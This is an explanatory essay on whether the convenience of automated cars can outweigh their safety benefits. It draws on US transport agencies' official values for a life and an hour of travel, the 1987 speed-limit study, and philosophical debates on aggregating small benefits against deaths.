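The convenience that adds miles may also lead more people to use automated cars, which save lives only if people use them. Suppose one car cuts the risk of death per mile by 95% but is so slow and awkward that it does only 10% of the country's driving. Another cuts the risk by 80%, is pleasant enough to take over half of all driving, and leads its users to travel 50% more. At the 2025 death toll, the first would save about 3,500 lives a year and the second about 12,800, even after subtracting the deaths from extra travel.

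The chauffeur experiment supports the idea that convenience changes what people do. The households drove their other cars 53% fewer miles while they had the chauffeur, and some stopped using them altogether. Waymo's growth also supports this idea. It provided 250,000 paid trips a week in May 2025 despite its higher fares, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo rides cost more than Uber or Lyft*, and by September 2026 it was open in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Interest in riding doesn't seem to depend on liking the company, since YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that more people were considering using Waymo even though the public's impression of it had worsened during the year.

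But fear of crashes is still a barrier. In a 2024 JD Power survey of riders and non-riders, 78% gave priority to a safe ride, according to Automotive Dive. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reported that awareness of automated cars was growing faster than confidence in them. In the Los Angeles survey, only 9% considered them safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any mode of transport. Only 5% had used one in the past year, compared with 28% for services such as Uber and Lyft, though some of the other 95% may live outside the service area. If most people think a car is likely to crash, making it more comfortable probably won't win them over.

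Riding in an automated car may increase people's trust in the technology. JD Power found in 2024 that 76% of people who had ridden in one were confident in the technology, 56 percentage points more than in the general population. Part of this gap exists because people who already trust the cars are more likely to try them. But in Obi's surveys of states with robotaxis, the share of people comfortable with automated cars rose from 35% in spring 2025 to 63% by the following winter. Curiosity or a wish for privacy could get people into their first robotaxi, and an uneventful journey could then increase their trust more than crash statistics would.

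This is a good reason to make automated cars cheap, pleasant and easy to find, but a weaker reason to make them less cautious. If a company let its cars take more risks, so that they cut deaths per mile by 70% instead of 80%, their share of all driving would have to rise from 50% to about 57% to save as many lives, before counting any extra travel. There is little evidence on whether less cautious cars would attract that many more drivers.

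## How do governments weigh a life against an hour?

Governments routinely weigh lives against hours, because a new bridge or a lower speed limit usually changes both the number of deaths and the time people spend traveling. American officials convert both into dollars. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, every transport rule needs an economic analysis, and the Department publishes standard values for a life and an hour of travel. Dividing the first by the second gives the official version of *w*, the number of hours a regulator treats as equal in value to one life.

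### What a small cut in risk is worth

The *value of a statistical life* is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose a safer road would cut each of 100,000 people's yearly risk of death by one in 100,000. On average, it would save one of them a year, though nobody can say which one. If each person would pay $142 a year for it, together they would pay $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life.

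The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version that took effect on 20 March 2026, gives the current official value of a statistical life as $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The figure was $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012.

The $9.1 million figure came from studies of wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so economists compare workers whose jobs differ in the risk of death but are otherwise alike, to estimate how much extra pay people accept for the added risk. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (2013) draws on nine such studies. Analysts in the 1960s and 1970s had counted only the earnings a victim would have lost, which made a retired person's life worth almost nothing. Since 2013 the Department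 has kept the wage-based method and raised the figure each year with prices and real incomes.

### What an hour is worth

The *value of travel time savings* is the amount a traveller would pay to avoid an hour of travel. For local personal trips, including commuting, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) sets it at half of hourly household income. Median household income in 2015 was $56,516, or about $27.20 an hour over 2,080 working hours, so an hour of travel was worth $13.60. The guidance values travel on the job at the full cost of employing the traveller.

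Personal time gets a lower rate partly because most salaried people can't turn a saved half hour into pay, and partly because one income often supports several people. The exact share is a judgement, and the Department treats anything from 35% to 60% of income as plausible.

The hourly rate is now $21.80 in 2024 dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of slides for grant applicants. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists this as the rate for personal travel, but it is probably an average that includes some business trips. The federal method values personal trips between cities at 70% of income and local ones at 50%. Caltrans lists $28.20 for personal trips between cities, which implies a rate of about $20.10 for local ones, less than the $21.80 it lists.

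The slides apply both values to a hypothetical railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years and 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes for trains. A $50 million project with a bridge would end the deaths and the waiting. The yearly benefit would be $9.59 million from preventing 0.7 deaths and $403,155 from saving time, so safety makes up 96% of the total.

In May 2025 the Department went back to discounting future benefits at 7% a year, instead of the 3.1% in its November 2024 guidance, and stopped recommending that applicants put a price on carbon emissions. A life saved 20 years from now therefore counts for about a quarter as much as one saved today, where it used to count for more than half. The same discount applies to hours, so these changes don't affect the comparison between lives and time. The methods for valuing lives and hours are still those of 2013 and 2016.

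### The break-even

If a life is valued at $13.7 million and an hour at $21.80, both in 2024 dollars, *w* is about 630,000 hours per life. At that rate, saving every American driver a minute a day is worth as much as preventing about 2,500 deaths a year.

The invented crossing has about 26,000 hours of delay for each death, far below the official rate of 630,000, so the safety benefit is larger. Americans as a whole spend 2.6 million hours at the wheel for each death, about four times the official rate. Automation would not have to make those hours much easier for the time benefit to exceed the safety benefit.

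To find the break-even, multiply the 2025 toll by the current value of a life and divide by the hours people spend driving:

36,640 × $14.2 million ≈ $520 billion

$520 billion ÷ 96 billion hours ≈ $5.42 an hour.

If automation makes an hour in the car more than $5.42 less unpleasant, that benefit is worth more, by official values, than ending every road death in the country. The $5.42 is about a quarter of the official value of an hour, and the share stays close to a quarter if every input is from 2024. The stated-choice surveys put the benefit of a privately owned automated car at roughly 30% of the value of an hour. That would be worth about $6.50 an hour, or $630 billion a year, compared with $520 billion for the lives.

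The Department has not put a price on being relieved of driving. Its tables give drivers and passengers the same hourly value, so an analyst who used only those tables would count no benefit from automation turning drivers into passengers. But it does have a rule for comfort. When a train operator adds seats, the benefit is the difference between the value of a standing hour and a seated hour, multiplied by the number of hours. The calculation above applies the same rule to driving, which seems fair because the Department lists stressful driving among the discomforts it would like to count but can't easily measure.

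The result depends heavily on which values are chosen from the official ranges. In 2013 the Department told analysts to test values of a life from $5.2 million to $12.9 million, around a central $9.1 million. If that range is scaled up to today's prices and time is valued at 35% to 60% of income, the break-even falls between about an eighth and about half of the value of an hour. The 30% estimate is inside that range, so it is uncertain which benefit is larger, even if the safety benefit counts only deaths.

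### Adding injuries and damage

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Guidance for Discretionary Grant Programs* (2024) assigns dollar values to injuries as well as deaths. In 2023 dollars, these range from $118,000 for a possible injury to about $1.25 million for an incapacitating one. The guidance values an average fatal crash at $14.8 million, an average injury crash at $329,500, and a crash that only damages vehicles at $9,500.

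A fatal crash therefore counts for about 45 times as much as an injury crash, but injury crashes are about 50 times as common. American police record about 1.7 million injury crashes a year, and perhaps 4.2 million that cause only property damage. Including both kinds more than doubles the value of safety. The table uses 2023 dollars throughout, and the value of an hour that year was $21.10.

| What automation prevents | Value per year | Break-even per hour of driving | Share of the value of an hour |
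|---|---|---|---|
| Every death | $484 billion | $5.04 | 24% |
| Every crash the police record | $1,098 billion | $11.43 | 54% |
| 80% of the crashes the police record | $878 billion | $9.15 | 43% |
| Every crash, including injury crashes nobody reports | $1,361 billion | $14.18 | 67% |

The last row uses Waymo's assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Its figure is probably too high, because unreported injuries tend to be minor.

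When injuries are counted as well as deaths, preventing 80% of recorded crashes would be worth $878 billion a year, while making each hour in the car 30% less burdensome would be worth about $608 billion. The time benefit would be larger only if automation prevented less than about 55% of the harm from crashes. So official accounting puts convenience above safety when it counts only deaths, but probably not when it counts all the harm from crashes, at least for cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be.

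The time side of this comparison counts only drivers. If automation also made journeys shorter, passengers would gain too, and the Department's average is 1.52 people per car. The safety side ignores the extra travel that easier driving would cause, and the additional crashes that some of that travel would bring. People who choose to travel more would benefit, though economists value this benefit at less than the benefit to existing travellers, because the new trips weren't worth making before.

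### Comparing hours with hours

Some people will distrust any calculation that puts a dollar figure on a life. The same comparison works in hours. Suppose each person who dies on the road loses 40 years of life, and is awake for 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year. Then the yearly loss is

36,640 × 40 × 5,840 ≈ 8.6 billion waking hours.

Americans spend about 11 times as long driving. Divided among 260 million drivers, the lost years come to 33 hours per driver per year, or about five and a half minutes a day.

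Time spent driving isn't lost the way a dead person's time is, because drivers can still talk to their children or listen to the radio. But making driving 30% easier is still worth 29 billion hours a year to them, more than three times the 8.6 billion.

Counting hours therefore gives safety less weight than counting dollars does. On these assumptions, each death takes away about 234,000 waking hours, while the official *w* is 630,000, about 2.7 times as many. The difference is plausible because people want to avoid death out of fear and because they have families, as well as because it shortens their waking time. An hour of someone's life may also be worth more than an hour's relief from traffic, but a count of hours treats the two as equal.

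### What American states accepted in 1987

Both official values come from individuals' choices about jobs and trips. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone studied a choice made by governments instead. Federal law had limited speeds to 55 miles an hour nationwide since 1974. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstates, and forty states did. Legislators who raised the limit accepted more deaths in return for quicker journeys, so they can have valued a life at most at the number of hours gained for each additional death.

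Those numbers are hard to work out because people slow down where a road is dangerous or the weather is bad. When the researchers compared speeds with deaths, they found almost no relationship, so they used only the changes in speed that came from the new limit. They had complete data from 1982 to 1993 for 21 of the states that raised the limit. They compared rural interstates in these states with those in seven states that stayed at 55, and with other kinds of road where the old limit still applied.

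Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that the higher speed limit raised speeds by only about 2 miles an hour, or 3.5%, but raised the death rate by roughly 35%. The states that adopted it saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, give or take about a third.

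At today's $21.80 an hour, 125,000 hours would be worth $2.7 million, a fifth of the Department's value for a life in the same year's dollars. By the Department's values, raising the limit did more harm than good. If automated driving were judged by the states' standard instead, 36,640 deaths would be worth 4.6 billion hours, and making driving about 5% easier would be worth more than preventing all of them.

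The inference depends on legislators knowing what they were choosing and choosing roughly what their voters wanted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004), in *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life*, argue that they did. A 1984 National Research Council report had set out the effects of speed limits on deaths, and no state that raised its limit lowered it again. But a legislator can know the statistics and still underrate deaths that no one will trace to the vote. Separately, the study would overstate how many deaths the higher limit caused if officers who no longer had to stop drivers for going 60 on the interstate went to patrol the comparison roads and made them safer.

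The estimates for single states are also very noisy, ranging from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three of the 21 are statistically significant. If journals had published only those three, the average would have been $2.31 million, twice the $1.14 million for all 21 states. The researchers suspect that estimates from other settings are too high for the same reason. If the wage studies behind the Department's figure were inflated by the same factor, the break-even for deaths would fall from $5.42 an hour to about $2.70.

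### Objections to the prices

The Department agrees with the many people who object that $14.2 million isn't what a life is worth. Its 2013 guidance says the figure concerns "the valuation of reductions in risks" and stops working when the risk is large enough for the payment to take up much of a person's income. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death can't pay $14.2 million to avoid certain death, and wouldn't accept it in exchange for dying.

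Most road users, though, face only small risks. The guidance's example is a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a car crash in a given year, which is close to the average American's risk. At the official rate, ending that risk is worth $1,420 a year to one person, while making an hour's driving a day 30% easier is worth about $2,400. A driver could prefer the easier driving without being confused about the value of her life, just as people accept a small risk when they drive to a better restaurant across town. The official rate is harder to defend for someone whose risk is much higher than average, and it doesn't settle what we owe to the people who do die.

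A different worry is that minutes don't add up to hours. A road scheme that saves a million people twenty seconds each has saved over 5,000 hours on paper, though perhaps nobody can do anything with twenty seconds. The Department's 2016 guidance acknowledges research suggesting that very small savings may be worth next to nothing. It counts every minute equally anyway, because nobody has shown where the threshold lies, and because any large saving is made up of many small ones. (Three schemes that each save a commuter two minutes save her six.)

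This problem is more serious when automation shortens journeys than when it frees the driver's time during them, because it would relieve the driver for the whole trip. The official method also assumes that small benefits to many different people should be added together and weighed against someone's death. Whether they should is a separate moral question.

Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. If poorer people would pay less for safety, a method based strictly on willingness to pay would spend less on protecting them. The Department avoids this by using one value of life for everyone, regardless of age or income. It bases the value of time on the national median income and tells analysts not to substitute local incomes. The campaign group Transportation for America still objects that scaling time to household income counts a wealthy person's saved time for more than a minimum-wage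 worker's. The single rate mostly answers this objection for local travel, but the complaint is fair for air and high-speed rail, where the Department uses passengers' higher incomes and values a personal hour at $51.50, compared with $19.40 for local trips in the same year's dollars.

Income may affect the ranking less than it affects the dollar figures. If the value of a life and the value of an hour rise in step with income, as the Department assumes, rich and poor people would trade lives for hours at the same rate. Earlier research, which the Department used until 2013, found that the value of a life rises only about half as fast as income. Then someone earning half the median income would value a life at about 37% more hours than the median earner would, and a ranking based on poorer people's preferences would put somewhat more weight on safety.

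The people who gain the time may not be the people who die. The official totals don't show this, since an hour counts the same whoever saves it. In its 2024 guidance, the Department recognises that a project can make some people worse off even when its total benefits exceed its costs. It encourages applicants to describe who gains and who loses, but has no recommended method for giving the losers extra weight. Speed is the clearest case. Van Benthem points out in *Do We Need Speed Limits on Freeways?* that a driver who goes faster saves time but passes on some of the harm to others, as pollution and as injuries to other drivers.

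If automated cars are much safer, even pedestrians who never ride in one gain, because the cars are less likely to hit them, and there are no losers to compensate. The objection does apply to particular decisions, such as letting the cars drive faster or sending them out empty on errands, where the owner gets the convenience and pedestrians take on the additional risk.

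## Can small gains for millions outweigh the deaths of a few?

The official method relies on *aggregation*, which means adding up benefits or harms to different people to decide what ought to be done. Many philosophers reject aggregation when each benefit is tiny and the harm is a death.

Suppose a policy would save 10 million commuters five minutes each working day and cause ten more deaths a year. Over 250 working days, each commuter would gain about 21 hours, and together they would gain 208 million hours, or about 21 million for each additional death. The official American rate values one life at about 630,000 hours, so by that standard the time saved is worth about 33 times the lives lost. But ten more people would die each year for a gain of no more than five minutes a day to any one commuter.

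### From headaches to a death

The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts aggregation even where most people find it outrageous. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argues that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of mild, hour-long headaches. He is writing for consequentialists, who judge an act by how good its outcome is.

He builds a chain of comparisons. One death is less bad than a large enough number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. He then relies on "better than" being transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It follows that one death is better than some vast number of headaches.

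Anyone who denies the conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons that lead to it or give up transitivity. The obvious comparison to reject is the one between death and mutilation, but that means believing that one death is worse than the mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Norcross shows the problem with giving up transitivity by imagining the driver of a runaway trolley who has to choose between killing one person, breaking a million people's legs and giving ten billion people headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver does, another option would have been better.

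### The speed-limit argument

Norcross then tries to show that most people already accept something very similar:

1. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year.
2. The cost would be a loss of convenience to many people.
3. Most people believe that the country has no moral duty to impose such a limit.
4. No morally important difference separates letting people die for drivers' convenience from killing one person to prevent headaches.

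So people who see nothing wrong with higher speed limits can't dismiss killing one person to spare many others headaches as obviously wrong. Some readers told Norcross he had only convinced them that we have a duty to impose the 50 mph limit. He answers that the same reasoning supports a limit of 40, then 30, then a ban on private cars, and that very few people would go that far.

The states that raised their speed limits in 1987 provide good evidence that higher limits cost lives. Calling the benefit "convenience" is less accurate, because faster roads also bring patients to hospital and goods to shops. But most people would probably keep the higher limit even if its only benefit were a quicker drive. The argument therefore depends on whether the two cases differ, and Norcross considers eight possible differences.

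### The search for a difference

Two of the differences concern who the victims are. Nobody can identify the people who die because of a higher speed limit, whereas the person killed to cure headaches is known. Norcross imagines that a disaster kills nearly everyone within twenty miles of the Empire State Building. It would be wrong for the governor to have the few survivors listed and shot, and just as wrong for him to drop a hydrogen bomb on them so that nobody could ever learn who they were.

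Deaths from a higher speed limit seem to matter just as much even if there is no fact about who would have lived under a lower one. A law ordering the execution of two voters, drawn at random after it passes, is no better than a law that names them. Norcross also imagines a president who lets a computer choose at random which of two prisoners to spare. His vice president unplugs the computer, and both prisoners die. Nothing had settled which of them would have lived, yet the vice president has done something as bad as killing one person. These arguments seem right, and they apply to automated driving too, since a company choosing its software doesn't know whom a bad choice will kill. Norcross accepts that people are less moved by unknown victims, as charities know, but doesn't accept that those victims matter less.

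Other differences concern what the victims chose or gained. Elected governments set speed limits, so the victims may have chosen the system that killed them. But Norcross points out that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, that speed limits were not an issue in the campaign, that children can't vote, and that some victims probably backed candidates who wanted lower limits. The victims may also have gained from faster roads while they lived, though some were pedestrians and some died of air pollution without going near a car. And killing a headache sufferer to relieve the others would be no less shocking if someone cured her own headache first.

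Children don't choose to travel, and many adults can't reach a doctor or a grocery shop except by road, which weakens the argument that the victims accepted the risk by travelling.

The last three objections concern how the death comes about. The first is that a higher speed limit might, by some remote chance, kill nobody. Norcross replies that killing for headaches would seem no better if the victim played Russian roulette with a thousand-chamber gun that had one empty chamber. The second is that a government that keeps the limit high lets people die rather than killing them, which many people think is less bad. Norcross grants this for the sake of argument, but says that if killing is a hundred times worse, it takes proportionately more beneficiaries to justify it. The distinction blocks his conclusion only if killing one person is worse than letting everyone die, including that person.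 He gives the same reply to the third objection, which rests on the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it.

Norcross also considers the two distinctions together. In one case, a bomb in Disneyland will destroy all life on Earth if it detects anyone in the park at noon, and the only way to stop it is for a sharpshooter to kill a man who has wandered in. Surely she may shoot. In another, Fred is carrying the only cure for a town's headaches and hurrying to catch a train when he passes a drowning baby. If he walks on, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death, but most people would find this about as outrageous as killing someone to cure the headaches.

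The baby example is a serious problem for anyone who thinks only the killing is wrong. The distinction between killing and letting die is also less useful to a car company than to a legislature. A legislature that leaves a speed limit unchanged can say it is letting people die, but the company's own software is driving the car that hits someone.

### Where the argument is weak

The philosopher Erik Carlson replied in 2000 that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that the comparison with speed limits is dubious. The chain does have a gap, because Norcross supposes that anyone who denies it must believe in some harm so bad that one case outweighs any number of any lesser harm. But suppose that harms run in severity from 0 to 100, and that enough harms of 55 can outweigh a 60, enough harms of 52.5 can outweigh a 55, and so on, with each step half the size of the one before.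 Every harm in the chain can then be outweighed by something slightly milder, yet the steps never get below 50 and so never reach headaches. This view still implies that a harm of 51 is worse than any number of harms of 50, and it is hard to see why such a small difference should matter so much.

Norcross's comparison with speed limits is weakest where he deals with shared benefit and accepted risk. He answers each objection by pointing to victims who don't share the benefit or haven't accepted the risk. But most people on the road both gain from the faster journey and run the risk, and many would choose the higher limit for themselves if they knew their own chance of dying, whereas nobody would choose to die for other people's headaches. Fast roads may wrong the children and pedestrians on Norcross's list, but it could still matter whether the people at risk would accept the bargain.

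In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross uses the risks people accept to argue that enough small benefits can outweigh a death. He imagines five million people with bad headaches who each drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller, at a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Most people would agree that the trips are better than the headaches. Five deaths are expected, and the chance that nobody dies is less than 1%, so he thinks it would be better still if one person died for certain instead. By transitivity, he concludes, one death is better than five million headaches.

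People who don't think morality is about ranking outcomes can refuse that last step, so Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, makes a similar argument without it. Someone has swallowed poison, and there are two antidotes. One will certainly save him but leave him with a headache. The other will also cure the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to save him. It seems fine to bring him the second antidote, and to do the same for every later victim. But over enough billions of victims, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die so that the rest can be free of headaches. Dougherty concludes that we can't both tolerate tiny risks for small benefits and refuse to trade a life for many small benefits, but he doesn't say which to give up.

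One way out is the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person may ignore a tiny risk once but not when she takes it many times. On this view, a company whose software drives every car in a fleet would have to take seriously risks that each human driver may ignore.

### Justifying a policy to one person at a time

The best-known alternative to aggregation is the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a million people can't combine their small complaints into a big one.

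If we judge the commuter policy by what actually happens to people, we compare the complaint of someone who dies under it with the complaint of one commuter who arrives five minutes later without it. The person who dies has the stronger complaint, so the policy fails even if a billion commuters benefit. This gives lives absolute priority over time.

Scanlon's rule has difficulty with a much easier choice, between saving one stranger and saving two. Each of the three has the same complaint, so nothing seems to favour saving the two. Scanlon replies that one of the two balances the single stranger, and the other breaks the tie. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, objects that this doesn't show why saving a billion should matter more than saving two. Zhang also objects that, unless something rules it out, enough headaches could tie with a death and then break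 the tie.

### Which claims are close enough to count

Scanlon prevents small gains from adding up to outweigh a death by requiring *relevance*, meaning that weaker claims count together against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. According to Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, someone with this view might cure 1,000 people of paraplegia instead of saving one life, but refuse to let any number of half-hour headaches outweigh that life. Half-hour headaches can still be added together and weighed against hour-long ones.

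It is harder to explain why closeness should matter, and Kelleher is not sure that anything but firm intuition supports it. Zhang tries to explain it with the example of a stamp collector who can't afford a rare stamp but would inherit money if his uncle died. The stamp gives him no reason to hide his uncle's asthma medicine, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh, because the value of a human life makes it inappropriate to set a stamp against it. In the same way, Zhang argues, the prospect of curing a headache stops being a reason when someone else's life is at stake, but the prospect of preventing paraplegia remains one. Each person facing paraplegia can then insist, on her own behalf, on a rule that takes into account how many of them there are. Zhang can admit that a billion cured headaches add up to a great deal of well-being, because he denies only that the total bears on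 whom to save.

For the commuters, the relevance view gives the same answer as Scanlon's simpler rule, because losing five minutes is far less serious than dying. But it would change other comparisons in automated driving. Severe injuries would count alongside deaths, so a design that killed slightly more people but paralysed far fewer might be better. The independence that a car could give a blind person might also count.

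The commuter could object that "five minutes" understates her claim. Over 40 years she would gain about 830 hours, or 52 waking days. Kelleher allows gains to be added up within one life, though he resists adding them across lives. He uses this to answer the economist and philosopher John Broome, who described an apparently acceptable policy that prevents many headaches but causes a death. He replies that such a policy is permissible only so far as it can be defended in terms of each person's own gains and losses. Gaining 52 days may still not be close to avoiding a death, but it matters more than avoiding a headache.

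Kelleher reports a separate objection from Norcross. Suppose broken legs are relevant to losing both arms, and losing both arms is relevant to death, but broken legs are not relevant to death. You can save one person's life, 1,000 people's arms or a million people's legs, and you set off to save the life. Then a fallen tree blocks the way to the people with broken legs. Now you must save the arms, because the arms take priority when the only other option is the life. Kelleher sees nothing odd in this. If Scrabble player A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, which of them to bet on can depend on whether the third is still playing. That reasoning is acceptable for a bet but troubling for transport policy, because an official could change which project is right by adding one that nobody intends to build.

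### Risks beforehand or deaths afterwards

Scanlon's rule and the relevance view both forbid the commuter policy if we judge it by the deaths that follow. They would then seem to forbid most driving as well, since nearly every trip people make for pleasure adds to the death toll. Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, presses this point in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that contractualists have to choose when to ask for people's agreement and that either choice causes trouble.

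If we judge a policy *afterwards*, when each person knows how things turned out for her, almost any policy can be rejected by someone who died because of it. Broome called this "moral gridlock". If we judge it *beforehand*, when people know only their chances, nearly everyone will accept whatever has the best expected results for the average person, and contractualism becomes a form of aggregation.

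The commuter policy is easy to justify if we judge it before anyone knows who will die. Spread evenly, the expected deaths raise each commuter's yearly risk of dying by one in a million. At the official rate, avoiding that risk is worth about 38 minutes of her time a year, and the policy saves her 21 hours. Her own gain is therefore enough to justify the policy to her, without counting the gains to the other 9,999,999 commuters.

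Fried finds that contractualists usually mix the two standpoints, treating known victims one way and unknown victims another. She illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town may let its ambulances speed if that saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, since everyone's chances improve. But it may not fit the ambulances with a device that stops them braking for a pedestrian in their path, even if braking would kill the five patients inside. Scanlon makes a similar distinction. Broadcasters must interrupt a World Cup match to free a technician in severe pain under live wires, however many people are watching. But if they take adequate precautions, they may build new transmission towers for better reception, knowing that some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as his.

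Fried doubts that there are two kinds of conduct here. She describes a vaccine given to 10 million people with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction, the same numbers as in the commuter policy. We can describe this as a tiny risk to each person or as ten expected deaths, and the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. She argues that it makes no sense to allow the vaccine under one description and forbid it under the other. She makes the same objection to the philosopher James Lenman. His reasoning suggests that one driver could permissibly go faster than the law should allow, because a law puts so many people at risk that some deaths are certain.

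Mixing the standpoints can also give absurd results. Fried cites a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz in which 100 people work in a field with a hidden mine. One passer-by can disarm it, but will certainly catch pneumonia. If he doesn't, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has only a 1-in-100 chance of being injured, so each one's discounted complaint is a tenth as strong as the passer-by's, and he is permitted to walk away.

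Fried thinks that people treat known victims differently because imminent death is vivid and horrifying. That may be true, but Kamm's braking device shows why the difference is hard to give up. Automation also makes the problem practical, because programmers decide how a car will respond to a pedestrian it has detected long before anyone knows who that pedestrian will be. Most people would forbid a rule that saved passengers time by braking late for someone in the road, however good the odds looked beforehand. A somewhat higher cruising speed, with full braking for anyone the car detects, is much easier to defend.

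### A defence of judging beforehand

In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, the philosopher Aaron James (2012) judges policies entirely before their outcomes are known. He accepts that judging them by actual outcomes would make the risks in most public policy unacceptable, but denies that the alternative is plain cost-benefit analysis. He argues that officials may add up costs and benefits only where no one has a reasonable complaint about the risks she herself has to bear.

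He also answers Fried's point about speeding drivers. The risk that one careful driver kills someone on a trip to the shop may be too small for the driver to take into account, but a regulator can see the same risk across thousands of trips and should act on it. A company operating a large fleet is in the regulator's position, since it controls how its cars drive on every trip and holds the crash records. James would treat the mine case as an easy rescue, because each worker faces a substantial chance of grave harm and the passer-by faces only an illness. This covers a 1 in 100 risk but leaves open how small a risk can be and still count as substantial.

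This seems the right standpoint for road policy, because whoever sets a speed limit or approves a software update has to decide before anyone can know who will die. It supports only a weighted priority for safety over time. It also differs from the official method more than Fried's charge suggests. The commuter policy shows this if the ten deaths occur among people who gain nothing from it, such as pedestrians beside the commuters' roads. The table gives how many hours a year each of these people would give up, at the official rate, to avoid the added risk.

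| People who share the added risk | Each one's yearly added risk of death | Worth avoiding, in hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 6.3 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 21 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63 |

The official total is the same in every row: 208 million hours saved and ten lives lost, so the policy goes ahead. Someone who has to justify the policy to each person separately will instead compare the last column with the 21 hours that each commuter gains. If the risk falls on fewer than about 300,000 pedestrians, each of them has a stronger complaint against the policy than any commuter has against dropping it, so the policy fails. If it falls on 100,000, each faces an added yearly risk about equal to the average American's risk of dying on the road.

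Fried agrees that people have a real objection if they know beforehand that they will do worse than others, but she thinks this is relatively rare. It may be less rare on the roads, because planners know which streets are dangerous to cross. Many people who cross those streets also travel by car and would save some time themselves, so the clearest losers would be people without cars who live beside a fast road.

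## Is a toll of tens of thousands of deaths a year acceptable?

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, used to ask his first-year students whether the country should accept a gift from an evil deity. The gift could be anything that made life more pleasant, except that it couldn't save lives. In return, the deity would pick a thousand young men and women at random each year and give them horrible deaths. Almost every student refused, shocked that anyone could ask, according to a passage from his 1985 book reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity*. Calabresi then asked them how the gift differed from the car, which took about 55,000 lives a year.

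Cars differ from the deity's gift in some ways. The deity kills on purpose, which drivers almost never do. Cars also save lives by getting people to hospital, though Calabresi eventually let the deity's gift save lives too. And nobody accepted the car and its deaths together, because the deaths mounted gradually while people came to depend on driving. But this history only explains why people live with the toll, not whether they are right to.

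### The risk to each person

One of Calabresi's former students, the law professor David Bernstein, thinks the question is loaded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Covid-19, the Evil Genius, and How to Think about Societal Risks*, he objects that it puts each student in the position of a central planner who decides whether other people die. He remembers the figure as 50,000 deaths a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 6,000 for each person in a country of 300 million, and suggests that people might accept such a risk for the benefits of cars. In 2025, with 36,640 deaths among roughly 340 million Americans, the risk was lower, at about 1 in 9,300.

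Bernstein adds that people control much of their own risk. They can stay sober, keep to the speed limit, buy a safer car or stay at home in an ice storm.

His point about control matters more than the size of the risk. A thousand deaths a year among the roughly 240 million Americans of 1985 would have meant a yearly risk of 1 in 240,000 for each person. Even if the deity chose only from the 30 million or so in their late teens and early twenties, each would have faced a risk of 1 in 30,000, far below the risk from cars. Someone who accepts cars only because the risk is small should be even more willing to accept the deity's offer, provided the gift is as good. Students who still refuse must have some other reason for accepting cars.

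A small yearly risk also adds up. At the 2025 rate, the chance of dying on the road over an 80-year lifetime is roughly 1 in 120, so eight or nine of a school's 1,000 pupils would be expected to eventually die that way. Most adults would probably still accept that risk in order to drive, since they already spend several times more on their cars than the official monetary value of the yearly risk.

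Bernstein admits he can't prove that his way of looking at the same deaths is sounder than Calabresi's. But a trade-off that suits the average adult may not suit everyone it affects.

### Children and pedestrians

A six-year-old in the back seat doesn't choose the car, the speed or the driver, and she can't tell whether the driver has been drinking. Bernstein's point about control doesn't apply to her. She does benefit from the trip to school or to her grandparents, so an adult might reasonably accept the risk on her behalf.

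A pedestrian without a car can choose where to cross the road and gets some benefit from traffic, since shops and ambulances depend on it. But he gains much less than a driver does, and he can't avoid the risk by not driving. Shill (2020) writes in *Should Law Subsidize Driving?* that "There is no opting out of this regime", because American law makes people without cars help pay for other people's driving, for instance through the price of groceries.

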